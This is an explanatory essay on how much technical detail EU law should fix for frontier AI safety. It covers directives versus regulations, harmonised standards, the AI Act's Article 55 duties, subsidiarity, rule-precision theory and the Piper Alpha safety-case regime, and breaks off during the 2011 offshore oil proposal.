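# Goal-Setting Directives and Prescriptive Rules for Frontier AI Safety: How Much Technical Detail the Law Should Fix

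## Directives, EU regulations, technical standards and the duties on frontier AI developers

Goal-setting directives and prescriptive rules are two ways of writing safety law. A European Union (EU) directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods. A prescriptive rule specifies the act, limit or test that the law requires. Governments have long used both for machinery, chemicals and workplaces, and they now face the same choice for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into their own products, so a dangerous ability in one model can spread widely. Developers know far more about these models than any legislature does, and a technical requirement that makes sense this year may be useless in two years. But a law that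 names only a goal may leave everyone unsure what it requires. Legislators therefore have to decide how much technical detail to fix in the law itself.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main test case. The European Commission's page *AI Act* describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act is a regulation rather than a directive, so it applies directly in every member state. Like many directives, though, it sets broad duties and leaves most of the technical content for others to supply later.

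### What a directive binds and what it leaves open

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lists the types of law the EU can make: EU regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions (European Union, 2012). Recommendations and opinions are not binding, and a decision that names its addressees binds only them. Most general lawmaking therefore takes the form of a directive or an EU regulation. A directive binds each member state it is addressed to "as to the result to be achieved", but leaves national authorities "the choice of form and methods". An EU regulation is binding in its entirety, including the means.

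A directive must be put into national law before it applies to companies or citizens. According to *European Union directives*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, the EU institutions adopt the directive and set a deadline, generally within two years, for transposition. In this step, each member state passes national law that achieves the directive's objectives and sends the text to the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a state fails to transpose the directive, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and a state that ignores the judgment risks a second case and a fine. If a state has not notified the Commission of any measures at all, the Commission can ask for a fine in the first case.

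The Working Time Directive of 2003, for example, sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on the working week, and each member state writes its own law on how to apply them.

According to EUR-Lex, if a state fails to transpose a directive, a person can still rely on it in court against the state, provided its terms are unconditional, clear and precise and give rights to individuals. Nobody can rely on it against another private party. A directive on frontier AI would place duties on companies, so in a member state that had not transposed it, a citizen could not enforce those duties against a developer and could at most claim compensation from the state.

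An EU regulation applies without transposition, but the EU may still depend on member states to implement it. Under the AI Act, each state had to set up national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems (those for uses such as hiring, marking exams or scoring credit) because these authorities and the technical standards were delayed. For general-purpose models, however, the Commission has exclusive competence to supervise, and national authorities have little part.

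### Subsidiarity, proportionality and harmonisation

Before the EU chooses a legal instrument, it must justify acting at all under the principle of subsidiarity, which allows it to act only where member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim and the EU can achieve it better. EUR-Lex's *Subsidiarity* lists three tests: whether the matter has cross-border aspects that member states cannot satisfactorily regulate, whether national action or inaction would conflict with the treaty, and whether EU action would produce clear benefits. These tests would clearly allow EU action on pollution in a river that runs through four countries, but not on a town library's opening hours. The protocol that contains the tests also expresses a preference for directives over EU regulations.

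Under the principle of proportionality, EU action must go no further than its aim requires. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain a small example. The original Act empowered the Commission to impose a binding template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems already on the market. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that such common conditions belong in binding law only where strictly necessary, and told the Commission to publish a voluntary template instead. They did not mention proportionality in explaining this change, but their reasoning is similar.

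The AI Act's drafters claimed in *Recital 176* to satisfy both principles. They asserted that member states cannot sufficiently achieve the Act's objective, that the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action, and that the Act does not go beyond what is necessary. The recital covers the whole Act in two sentences of treaty language, with no argument about frontier models in particular or about how detailed their developers' duties should be.

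Harmonisation replaces differing national rules with common ones, and it can be minimum or maximum. Minimum harmonisation lets member states set stricter rules than the EU law does. Under the Working Time Directive, for example, a government can legislate for longer rest periods. Maximum harmonisation rules this out. If EU law fully harmonises the safety of pressure vessels, a member state cannot demand thicker steel in a vessel that already meets the EU requirements.

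### How EU product law divides the work

The EU has more experience of leaving technical detail out of the law in product safety than in any other field, and the AI Act borrows heavily from it. The EU adopted this method after struggling in its early decades to harmonise products through directives that contained every technical and administrative requirement. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) attributes this "Old Approach" to national authorities, who went into great detail because they did not trust companies to be rigorous about health and safety. Until 1986 such laws also needed unanimity among the member states, which made them very difficult to adopt. Paul Channon, a British trade minister, told Parliament in March 1985 that technical harmonisation had proved "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

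A 1979 Court of Justice ruling provided part of the solution. Germany had kept Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, off its market because it contained too little alcohol. The Court ruled that a member state could exclude goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the EU only if they failed to meet essential requirements. The European Commission concludes that EU law therefore no longer needed to contain non-essential requirements, since breaching them could not justify keeping a product out.

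On 7 May 1985, national ministers in the Council of the European Communities adopted that idea as a method in *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985). They resolved to limit directives to essential safety requirements and leave the technical specifications to standards bodies, hoping to halt the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product". The New Approach, with later refinements, works in five steps.

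1. The law sets essential requirements, which are broad legal requirements whose technical content standards supply. They define the result to attain or the hazard to deal with, and leave the technical solution open.
2. The Commission consults the member states and sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The request identifies the legal requirements that the new standards should cover.
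3. A technical committee writes a draft. In CEN and CENELEC, the national standards bodies comment on the draft and then vote on it. A European standard that comes out of such a request is a harmonised standard.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It can also refuse, or cite the standard with restrictions, and a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection.
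5. From the date of citation, whoever follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. In its guidance on AI standards the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since the authority now has to disprove conformity.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A manufacturer with a better method can use it, but must then show that the product meets the essential requirements, usually with an outside assessor. The European Commission stresses that even when manufacturers follow a standard, they remain fully responsible for assessing all the risks of their product, including those the standard does not address.

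The European Commission argues that laws built on essential requirements need no regular updating for technical progress, because authorities judge a product against the technical know-how at the time it goes on sale. That is a large part of their appeal for a fast-moving technology such as AI. In 1985 the Council of the European Communities also said that essential requirements must be precise enough to create enforceable obligations in national law and to let certifiers apply them even if no standard exists. A law that can't be applied until standards are published would not meet that requirement.

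The European Commission counts some 27 directives produced by the method, compared with roughly 700 traditional ones for industrial products, yet the 27 opened whole sectors to free trade. The Commission considers the method suitable only when lawmakers can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, the products are similar enough for common requirements to fit them all, and the hazards lend themselves to standardisation. Pressure vessels easily meet these conditions, but frontier AI may not, because engineers have yet to agree on how to measure several of its more serious hazards.

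The EU has not yet tested the question for frontier models. The Commission's May 2023 request for AI standards covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and all ten concern high-risk AI systems. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, notes in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the request leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models.

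### Four ways to write a safety duty

Essential requirements are one kind of goal-setting law, which states the result and leaves the method open. The main alternatives are prescriptive rules, management-based duties and a general duty of care. A management-based duty requires a company to plan, document and carry out its own risk management, and it suits hazards whose results are hard to measure. A general duty of care leaves a court or supervisor to decide what care each case required.

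The differences are easiest to see in a single duty, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. The wordings and figures below are illustrative and appear in no statute.

| Kind of rule | The duty in that form | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | The developer shall keep the weights encrypted, give access to no more than 30 named employees, and require two of them to approve any copy. | A thirty-first employee has access. |
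| Goal-setting rule | The developer shall ensure that no attacker spending less than €10 million can obtain the weights. | A test team with a smaller budget obtains them, or a thief does. |
| Management-based duty | The developer shall identify the ways in which someone could steal the weights, write a plan against them, carry it out and review it every six months. | The plan is missing, stale or a dead letter. |
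| General duty of care | The developer shall take reasonable care to prevent theft of the weights. | A court or supervisor finds that a careful developer would have done more. |

The rows differ in who decides, and when. Under the prescriptive rule, the legislature decides everything in advance, and a developer can comply fully while thieves still get in by a route nobody anticipated. The goal-setting rule fixes the level of protection and leaves the engineering to the developer, which is attractive as long as someone can find out what an attacker with €10 million can do. Under the management-based duty, the developer largely decides for itself how much risk to accept, and it can lose the weights without breaking the law if its plan was sound and its staff followed it. Under the duty of care, whether the developer did enough is often decided only after the damage has occurred.

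Real statutes mix these forms. The model directive that the Council of the European Communities drew up in 1985 has a general clause that allows products to be sold only if they do not endanger people, domestic animals or goods when properly installed, maintained and used. Essential requirements spell out this clause, and voluntary standards spell out the requirements, sometimes down to numerical values, so the more detailed provisions are less binding.

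The choice among the four is also separate from the choice between a directive and an EU regulation. The Old Approach laws were directives, which in principle left form and methods to the member states, but the "result" they required consisted of many pages of technical specification. An EU regulation can also contain only goals. "Leaving the means open" can therefore refer to a member state's freedom to write its own law or to a developer's freedom to choose its own safety measures, and a law can grant either without the other.

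### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act's heaviest duties on model developers are in Article 55, which covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This category matches the frontier only loosely, because the computation threshold is fixed while the best models keep improving, so a model may exceed the threshold and still be well behind them.

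The Act defines systemic risk, in short, as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale to products built on those models. The market effect must result either from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission sets out in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which have applied since 2 August 2025. On the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial online copy, a developer must:

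- evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities;
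- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties differ in kind. The evaluation duty looks prescriptive because it requires adversarial testing, but the Act specifies no particular test or passing score. The duty to assess and mitigate risk is management-based and sets no line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Incident reporting comes closest to a prescriptive rule, though its deadline is "without undue delay" rather than a fixed number of hours. The cybersecurity duty is written as a goal, but "adequate" is so open-ended that in practice it may work much like a duty of care. None of the four duties contains a numerical limit, and the computing threshold only helps determine which developers owe them.

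The Commission has since supplied some of the missing detail by publishing a template for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. For the rest, developers can choose how to comply. Article 55 lets them rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 serves this purpose. However, the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that such codes carry no presumption of conformity. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, following it will carry that presumption for the duties it covers. A developer that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance for the Commission to assess.

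## What subsidiarity implies about how detailed a safety law should be

Subsidiarity can be used to argue for keeping EU safety law short. The strongest textual support for this argument is the European Union's *Protocol (No 30) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (1997), which the member states agreed along with the Treaty of Amsterdam. The protocol set out the three tests for EU action (cross-border aspects, conflict with the treaty, clear benefits) and gave guidance on how much an EU law should contain. That guidance no longer has legal force, and its reasoning covers only some of the detail that a frontier AI law might leave out.

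### The Amsterdam Protocol

Frontier AI easily passes the three tests in paragraph 5. A model that a developer offers online in one member state is soon in use in all of them, so no government can deal with the risks alone. If each government wrote its own rules, developers would face different costs in different countries. And people who can evaluate such models are so scarce that the 27 governments gain by sharing them. But the tests only determine whether the EU may act, not how detailed its law should be.

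The tests are not demanding. *Fleshing out the subsidiarity concept*, a commentary from the Jean Monnet Center at New York University, calls them open-ended and the second one circular. Almost any difference between national laws can count as a distortion of competition, so legislators who want to act can nearly always find one. The commentary calls paragraphs 6 and 7 more interesting because they turn from whether the EU should act to how it should act.

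Under paragraph 6, EU action should take the simplest form that achieves its objective and allows effective enforcement. Other things being equal, the EU should prefer directives to EU regulations, and "framework directives to detailed measures". A framework directive sets the general outline and leaves the rest to others. Under paragraph 7, EU measures should leave "as much scope for national decision as possible" while securing their aim, and should, where appropriate, offer member states alternative ways to achieve it.

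Each of these preferences is conditional. A legislator who expected developers to exploit loose wording could cite the need for effective enforcement and write a detailed law without breaching the Protocol.

The European Parliament rejected the idea that subsidiarity favours looser laws. According to *Fleshing out the subsidiarity concept*, it objected in the 1990s when the Commission presented framework directives as a way of respecting the principle. It feared that such laws would be too soft to bind anyone and that governments might not transpose them properly. In its view, the EU should first show that it needs to act and then act firmly, which would mean that subsidiarity has no bearing on how detailed a law should be.

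The treaty wording gives some support to the opposite view. The UK Government's *Review of the Balance of Competences* (2014) quotes the Maastricht Treaty, under which the EU may act "only if and in so far as" member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective. The phrase "in so far as" limits how far the EU may act, as well as whether it may act at all. But how far a law goes is different from how long it is, since a one-sentence ban on all frontier models would take more choice away from member states than a fifty-page annex on the layout of incident reports.

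### What the Lisbon Treaty kept and dropped

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, replaced the Amsterdam text with *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality*, which keeps most of the procedure. The Commission must still consult widely before it proposes a law. It must justify each proposal with qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators, and take account of the need to minimise burdens on governments, companies and citizens. If it proposes a directive, it must also assess what rules the member states will have to write.

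The Lisbon Protocol dropped the guidance on substance: the three tests, the preference for directives or framework directives, and the instruction to leave scope for national decision. Article 296 TFEU, in the European Union's *Institutional and Financial Provisions*, now governs the choice of instrument. Where the treaties do not specify a type of act, the institutions select one "on a case-by-case basis", subject to proportionality. So the Commission, which wanted uniform AI rules across the single market, faced no treaty presumption in favour of a directive.

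Proportionality still limits detail, since it applies to the content and form of EU action. But it allows a law to be as detailed as its aim requires, even if a national government would have preferred to decide the matter itself. For example, a mandatory test for dangerous biological knowledge in a model could be proportionate and still leave member states no choice.

The Amsterdam preferences survive in the European Commission's guidance to its officials. The Commission's 2009 impact assessment guidelines, as reproduced by the UK Government, told officials to ask whether a proposal would leave "as much scope for national decision as possible". The Commission's *Principles of subsidiarity and proportionality* (2018) confirms that the current protocol lacks the Amsterdam criteria but that the Commission's own guidance incorporates them. That guidance does not bind the European Parliament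 or the Council, which often amend proposals heavily.

A task force of national parliamentarians and regional politicians, chaired by Commission Vice-President Frans Timmermans, tried to bring the criteria back into general use. Its report, the European Commission's *Active Subsidiarity* (2018), recommends that all EU institutions and national parliaments assess draft laws with a common grid based on these criteria. The report also discusses legislative density, meaning detailed technical prescriptions that narrow the discretion of national, regional and local authorities. The task force thought that directives in some areas had become so dense that they left too little room for national decisions, partly because member states did not sufficiently trust each other or the EU institutions. It also accepted that prescriptive law may be necessary to secure compliance and a level playing field.

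A directive on frontier AI could therefore end up as detailed as the EU's early product directives. If one member state is home to a leading developer and the other 26 suspect its government of going easy on the company, they will want the directive itself to spell out the developer's duties.

The Lisbon Protocol gave each national parliament two votes and eight weeks to object that a draft breaches subsidiarity. If the objections reach a third of all votes, the Commission must review the draft, though it can keep it unchanged. Between 2010 and the end of 2017, parliaments sent 409 objections and reached the threshold only three times, according to the European Commission's task force. The procedure does not expressly cover proportionality, so a parliament that accepts EU action on frontier AI but finds the draft too detailed has no clear right to object on that ground.

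The procedure also does not cover delegated acts, which the European Commission uses to amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law after it is adopted. The Commission acknowledges this gap. A short law that the Commission completes later may therefore give national parliaments less influence than a long one that they can read and dispute before adoption.

### Who chooses the means, and when

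The directive model combines two delegations, one concerning who decides and the other concerning when. The EU leaves the choice of means to the member states, and the legislator leaves the detail to people who will write it later. An ordinary framework directive does both, because each government writes its own rules during transposition.

A law can leave decisions to member states or leave technical detail for later without doing both. The AI Act gives member states hardly any say over the duties of model developers, but it leaves most of the detail to codes and standards written later at EU level. A directive could instead let each government choose among three incident-reporting systems that its annex sets out in full.

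The Amsterdam Protocol supports delegating the detail only to member states. Its aims include taking decisions "as closely as possible to the citizens of the Union" (preamble) and leaving room for national decision (paragraph 7). Neither aim is a reason to hand the detail to a standards committee or the AI Office. Citizens are no closer to those bodies than to the European Parliament, whose members they elect. National standards bodies vote on European standards, but the public does not elect them.

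So where national choice has no value, the Protocol's main reason for leaving out detail no longer applies. Legislators may still have good reasons to keep a law short, such as not knowing which test is right or expecting the right test to change within a year. But those reasons would apply just as much in a country with no regions or states, so an argument for a short frontier AI law that rests on subsidiarity alone is incomplete.

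The duty to minimise burdens, which survived the Lisbon changes, doesn't consistently favour short laws. A developer may spend less on filling in a prescribed two-page form than on asking lawyers what "without undue delay" means.

### Local variation against spillovers

Whether national choice has value is partly an economic question. In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates published his decentralisation theorem, on whether central or local government should provide a public good. *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises the trade-off he identified. A central government tends to provide the same level of the good everywhere, which suits some places badly. Local governments can adapt the level to their residents, but they ignore the benefits that spill over to their neighbours. If there are no spillovers and both would face the same costs, local provision is always at least as good as a uniform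 level.

Street lighting comes close to meeting these conditions. The residents of a town get nearly all the benefit, and towns differ in how much light they want. Frontier AI safety doesn't, because precautions taken in one country protect people in all the others.

To see how much this can matter, suppose there are 27 equal states, one of which hosts a developer. Let x be the amount of precaution the developer takes, such as the hours of expert testing before release. Each state gains b from every unit of x. The host state alone bears the cost, cx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the host considers only its own interests, it maximises bx − cx²/2 and chooses x = b/c. All 27 states together would maximise 27bx − cx²/2 and choose x = 27b/c.

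| | Host decides alone | All 27 decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution (x) | b/c | 27b/c |
| Host's net gain | 0.5b²/c | −337.5b²/c |
| Gain to each other state | b²/c | 27b²/c |
| Total net gain | 26.5b²/c | 364.5b²/c |

The host chooses one twenty-seventh of the level of precaution that is best for the 27 states together, and the states get about 7% of the net benefit they could have had. Goodwill is unlikely to solve the problem because the best joint outcome leaves the host worse off than if the developer took no precautions at all, as the right-hand column shows. The host will therefore accept that outcome only if the law binds it or the other states compensate it.

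The gap shrinks as the spillover shrinks. If every other state gained only a tenth as much as the host, the joint optimum would fall to 3.6b/c. With no spillover, it would be b/c, and the host could safely decide alone.

Real states are unequal, and many frontier developers have their headquarters outside the EU. No member state bears most of the cost of those developers' precautions. The same reasoning still applies to supervision, because a government that pays for skilled evaluators also protects 26 other member states that contribute nothing.

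The model also leaves out the benefit of local variation, which is the other half of Oates's trade-off. For developers' duties that benefit looks small. Estonians may be more or less cautious than the Portuguese, but a developer trains and guards the same weights for both, and can't secure them to two different levels. Governments can sensibly differ over what happens after release, such as whether doctors may rely on an AI model or schools may use it, but those rules apply to users and institutions, and a frontier safety law could leave them out.

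Larger spillovers can sometimes weaken the case for central rules. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, a 2007 CESifo working paper, shows that if local governments would spend more than the centre, greater spillovers can narrow the centre's advantage, because people elsewhere also benefit from the higher local spending. Something similar could happen with AI if the member states agreed on a weak common duty and forbade anything stricter. A government that would have demanded more of its own developer could no longer do so, and people in the other 26 states would lose protection too.

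Minimum harmonisation would avoid this outcome. *Tobin Meets Oates*, a study of how to divide public provision between levels of government, offers some support for it. In its model, people care about whether others have enough of a good as well as about their own share. Over a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient system has the centre guarantee a minimum and lets local governments add to it. But those local governments pay for the extra themselves, whereas a member state with stricter AI rules would impose much of the cost on a developer that serves the whole EU, and so partly on customers in other countries. The argument for letting member states exceed the minimum is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for schools or hospitals.

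### When to fix the detail

The timing of detail raises separate costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares laws whose content is set in advance with laws whose content is set only after someone has acted. Kaplow calls the latter "standards", meaning broad duties such as reasonable care rather than technical standards like those CEN publishes.

A rule takes more work to write than a broad duty, because someone must decide the right conduct beforehand. But that work is done once, whereas under a broad duty each company, and whoever later judges it, must work out what the duty requires in every case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and broad duties suit rare or varied ones. Rules also guide behaviour better, since people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

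Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's details are set from how complex they are. A rule fixed in advance can be as simple as a single number, while a judge applying a broad duty may weigh twenty factors. A legislature that leaves the details of an AI law for later therefore won't necessarily end up with a simpler law.

Some invented figures illustrate the comparison. Suppose that each redraft of a rule on model testing costs €5 million, including research, consultation and negotiation, and that applying the rule costs almost nothing. Suppose also that judging one case under a broad duty costs €0.4 million, and that there are 15 cases a year. The broad duty then costs 15 × €0.4 million = €6 million a year, which would pay for 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 revisions of the rule. If the technology forces more revisions than that each year, the broad duty is cheaper.

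The break-even point depends heavily on the number of cases. With five cases a year it falls to 0.4 revisions a year, or one every two and a half years, and with 60 cases it rises to 4.8 a year. Few companies build frontier models, which favours broad duties. However, the number of cases could grow quickly if the supervisor has to judge every significant update to every model.

The calculation omits the most important factor, the harm done by outdated rules and wrong judgements. Suppose each outdated rule allows €3 million of harm before anyone corrects it. Each revision then costs €8 million in total, and the break-even point drops to 0.75 revisions a year. If mistakes under the broad duty also cause €1 million of harm per case, the duty costs €21 million a year and the break-even point rises to about 2.6. The harm from a single catastrophe could outweigh every other figure, and nobody has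 good estimates of how likely either approach is to fail to prevent one. The calculation also ignores the cost of legal uncertainty to developers and the possibility that early decisions make later cases cheaper.

In practice, the EU legislature can't revise a statute 1.2 times a year. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. A rule that needs yearly revision can be worth having, but only in a form that is quicker to amend than a statute, such as a delegated act or a code.

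Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), gives a fuller account of what precision involves. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the rule-maker wanted. He illustrates the conflict between these qualities with three ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire:

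- A rule that nobody may fly after turning 60 is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air.
- A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" is close to the real aim, but people will interpret it in very different ways.
- Tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on could be objective and accurate, but they are laborious to apply.

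Lawmakers face the same choice when they define which frontier models a law covers. A threshold of 10^25 operations is like the age limit, "capabilities that match the most advanced models" is like the unreasonable-risk test, and a long list of scores on capability tests would be like the tables.

Diver argues that making a rule more precise may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication". Several of his other conclusions apply fairly directly to AI. Precision is especially useful against harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and where officials handle many disputes. Looser wording is better where classifying a case wrongly would have very serious consequences. It also suits penalties, because officials set relatively few of them and the right amount depends on the circumstances.

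His account of legislatures gives less support to short laws. The more people must agree on a text, and the more their values differ, the more they will favour vague wording, especially if fewer people will fill in the details later. The AI Act fits this description well because it needed the agreement of national governments and the European Parliament. Its duties on model developers may therefore be brief partly because agreement was hard, so their brevity is poor evidence that leaving the detail to others was wise.

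### Six parts of a frontier safety law

Diver warns that "generalizations about optimal rule precision are inherently suspect", because the best level of detail varies from rule to rule. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that for frontier AI, too, the right level of detail can differ between requirements, and that it can change over time. The table therefore applies the two theories separately to each of six parts of a law.

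| Part of the law | Is national choice valuable? | When should someone fix the detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk level | Hardly. Views on risk differ, but all states face the same model. | The EU legislature should state the level in words at the start, and add numbers once they can be measured reliably. |
| Evaluation method | No. The model is the same everywhere. | Later, in a text that is quick to amend, because methods change fast. |
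| Security of model weights | No. A theft in one state endangers all of them. | Basic controls, such as access logs, at the start; defences against the most capable attackers later. |
| Incident reporting | Very little. National forms would multiply the work and scatter the data. | At the start. Incidents are easy to hide, and a deadline and a form date slowly. |
| Inspection and penalties | Yes, where the work depends on national courts, procedures or police. | Powers and maximum fines at the start; the fine for each breach case by case. |
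| Threshold for coverage | No. A developer should not be covered in Spain and exempt in Italy. | A clear number at the start, with a fast way to change it. |

The acceptable risk level is the most difficult of the six. A precise limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model helps cause a mass-casualty attack, would be little use if nobody could measure the chance. But if the law sets no level, the choice is left to the developer or whoever writes the standards, and neither has a good claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. Legislators can at least name the outcomes they will not tolerate and say how sure a developer must be of avoiding them. Economics can't settle the level, which depends on how people value safety against the benefits of new models.

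Only inspection and penalties leave much room for national discretion. One country may require a judge's warrant before inspectors enter a data centre, while another lets an official authorise the visit, so a uniform procedure could clash with national law on searches. The AI Act leaves little such room for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them itself. A directive that relied on national supervisors would leave more, but the host state would again pay for precautions and receive only a fraction of the benefit.

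The argument for setting a numerical coverage threshold early is that companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them. Compute thresholds go out of date, so the number must be quick to amend. But fixing an evaluation number or test early could do real damage if developers aimed to pass it and stopped looking for dangers it missed.

### Four predictions

The two theories lead to four predictions, which the record of EU law and of the AI Act can test.

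1. National discretion over developers' duties adds delay without a better fit. Since the models are the same everywhere, differences between national versions of a duty should mostly reflect drafting traditions, politics or late transposition. A national rule that met a real local need would count against this prediction. So would a successful national experiment that other states went on to copy.

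2. National discretion keeps its value where national institutions differ. Governments should be able to reach similar results by different routes in matters such as inspection, court procedure and emergency response. If a single EU procedure works as well as the national ones in these areas, the case for a directive becomes very weak.

3. Leaving detail to standards works only if they arrive before the technology moves on. The relevant comparison is between the time a standard takes to write and the time its contents stay useful. A testing standard that takes four years to write, for a method that lasts 18 months, will be obsolete on publication.

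4. Fixing only the goal works only if someone can check the result. If neither the supervisor nor an independent evaluator can tell whether a model is safe enough, the developer's own account of its precautions becomes the main evidence, and a goal-setting law turns in practice into a management-based duty.

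## The case for a directive that leaves the means to member states

Supporters of a directive start from the institutions that would enforce a safety law. Inspectors, courts and ministries differ from one member state to the next, and a national parliament knows which of its agencies employs engineers and how long its courts take over a technical case. A single procedure written in Brussels for all 27 systems would fit some of them badly.

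Replacing rules that work also wastes some of the work a country has spent years on, such as training inspectors, writing guidance and settling unclear points with companies. An EU regulation displaces national law on the same subject, even where the old and new duties are nearly identical, whereas a directive requires a government to add only what its own law lacks.

Different national approaches also produce evidence about what works. If one country licenses a dangerous activity in advance and another audits it afterwards, governments can compare the results and copy the better method. A single EU rule would rule out that comparison, and any mistake in it would apply in every member state. A directive that sets only a minimum also lets a cautious government demand more without first persuading the other 26.

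Arguments like these prevailed in a dispute over offshore oil and gas between 2011 and 2013. That dispute is the best precedent supporters of a directive have, because the hazard was catastrophic, the technology was complex, and one member state already had a regime the others wanted to copy.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental, started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. When the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the public inquiry's report to Parliament, he said that Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, had blamed failures of communication and weak management control (Hansard, 1990). Fewer men might have died in the living quarters if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

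Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, and Occidental had already faced prosecution over some of them. But Cullen thought the system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, describe the law of the time as a set of prescriptive rules that encouraged a compliance mentality and gave companies little reason to study each platform's particular risks. Understaffing may have mattered as much as the style of the rules. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

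The government accepted Cullen's 106 recommendations. He wanted the new rules to mostly set goals, though he expected some detailed ones would still be needed. He also wanted to move oversight from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. His main proposal was that every operator write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its installation is acceptably safe.

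The first Safety Case Regulations followed in 1992. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2020), a review of the version that replaced them, sets out how the regime works:

1. The operator identifies what could cause a major accident and shows that it can control those hazards. It must reduce the risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate in cost.
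2. HSE assesses the safety case and decides whether to accept it. Anyone who runs an installation without an accepted safety case commits an offence.
3. The operator submits any significant change for acceptance and reviews the whole document every five years.
4. Inspectors check that the crew does what the safety case promises.

HSE calls this a goal-setting regime, though much of it is a management-based duty backed by HSE's power to withhold permission. HSE has used that power mainly as a threat. By the end of November 1995 it had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many only after the operators had committed to major improvements. That suggests the threat worked, although HSE could also have refused none because it was reluctant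 to close platforms.

Britain later improved the regime without waiting for other countries. Under the 1992 rules, an operator could expect to make about 16 submissions over a platform's 25-year life. The 2005 rules cut this to about six, so that inspectors could spend less time reading and more time offshore.

### How an EU regulation became a directive

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. The European Commission reviewed Europe's own rules and in October 2011 proposed an EU regulation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) argues that a regulation would be clearer, more consistent and quicker to take effect than a directive. Drilling rigs moved between countries with very different rules. Production was spreading in the Mediterranean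 and the Black Sea, where some governments had little experience of overseeing it. Even around the North Sea, national action had failed to produce common standards or comparable data.

The Commission estimated that offshore accidents cost the EU an average of €205–915 million a year. Its preferred package would halve that, saving €103–455 million a year at a cost of €134–140 million. At the low end, the package would cost more than it saved. The figures are also little help in choosing between a directive and an EU regulation. The Commission costed options ranging from guidelines through binding law to a new EU agency, but the proposal gives no separate figures for the two kinds of binding law.

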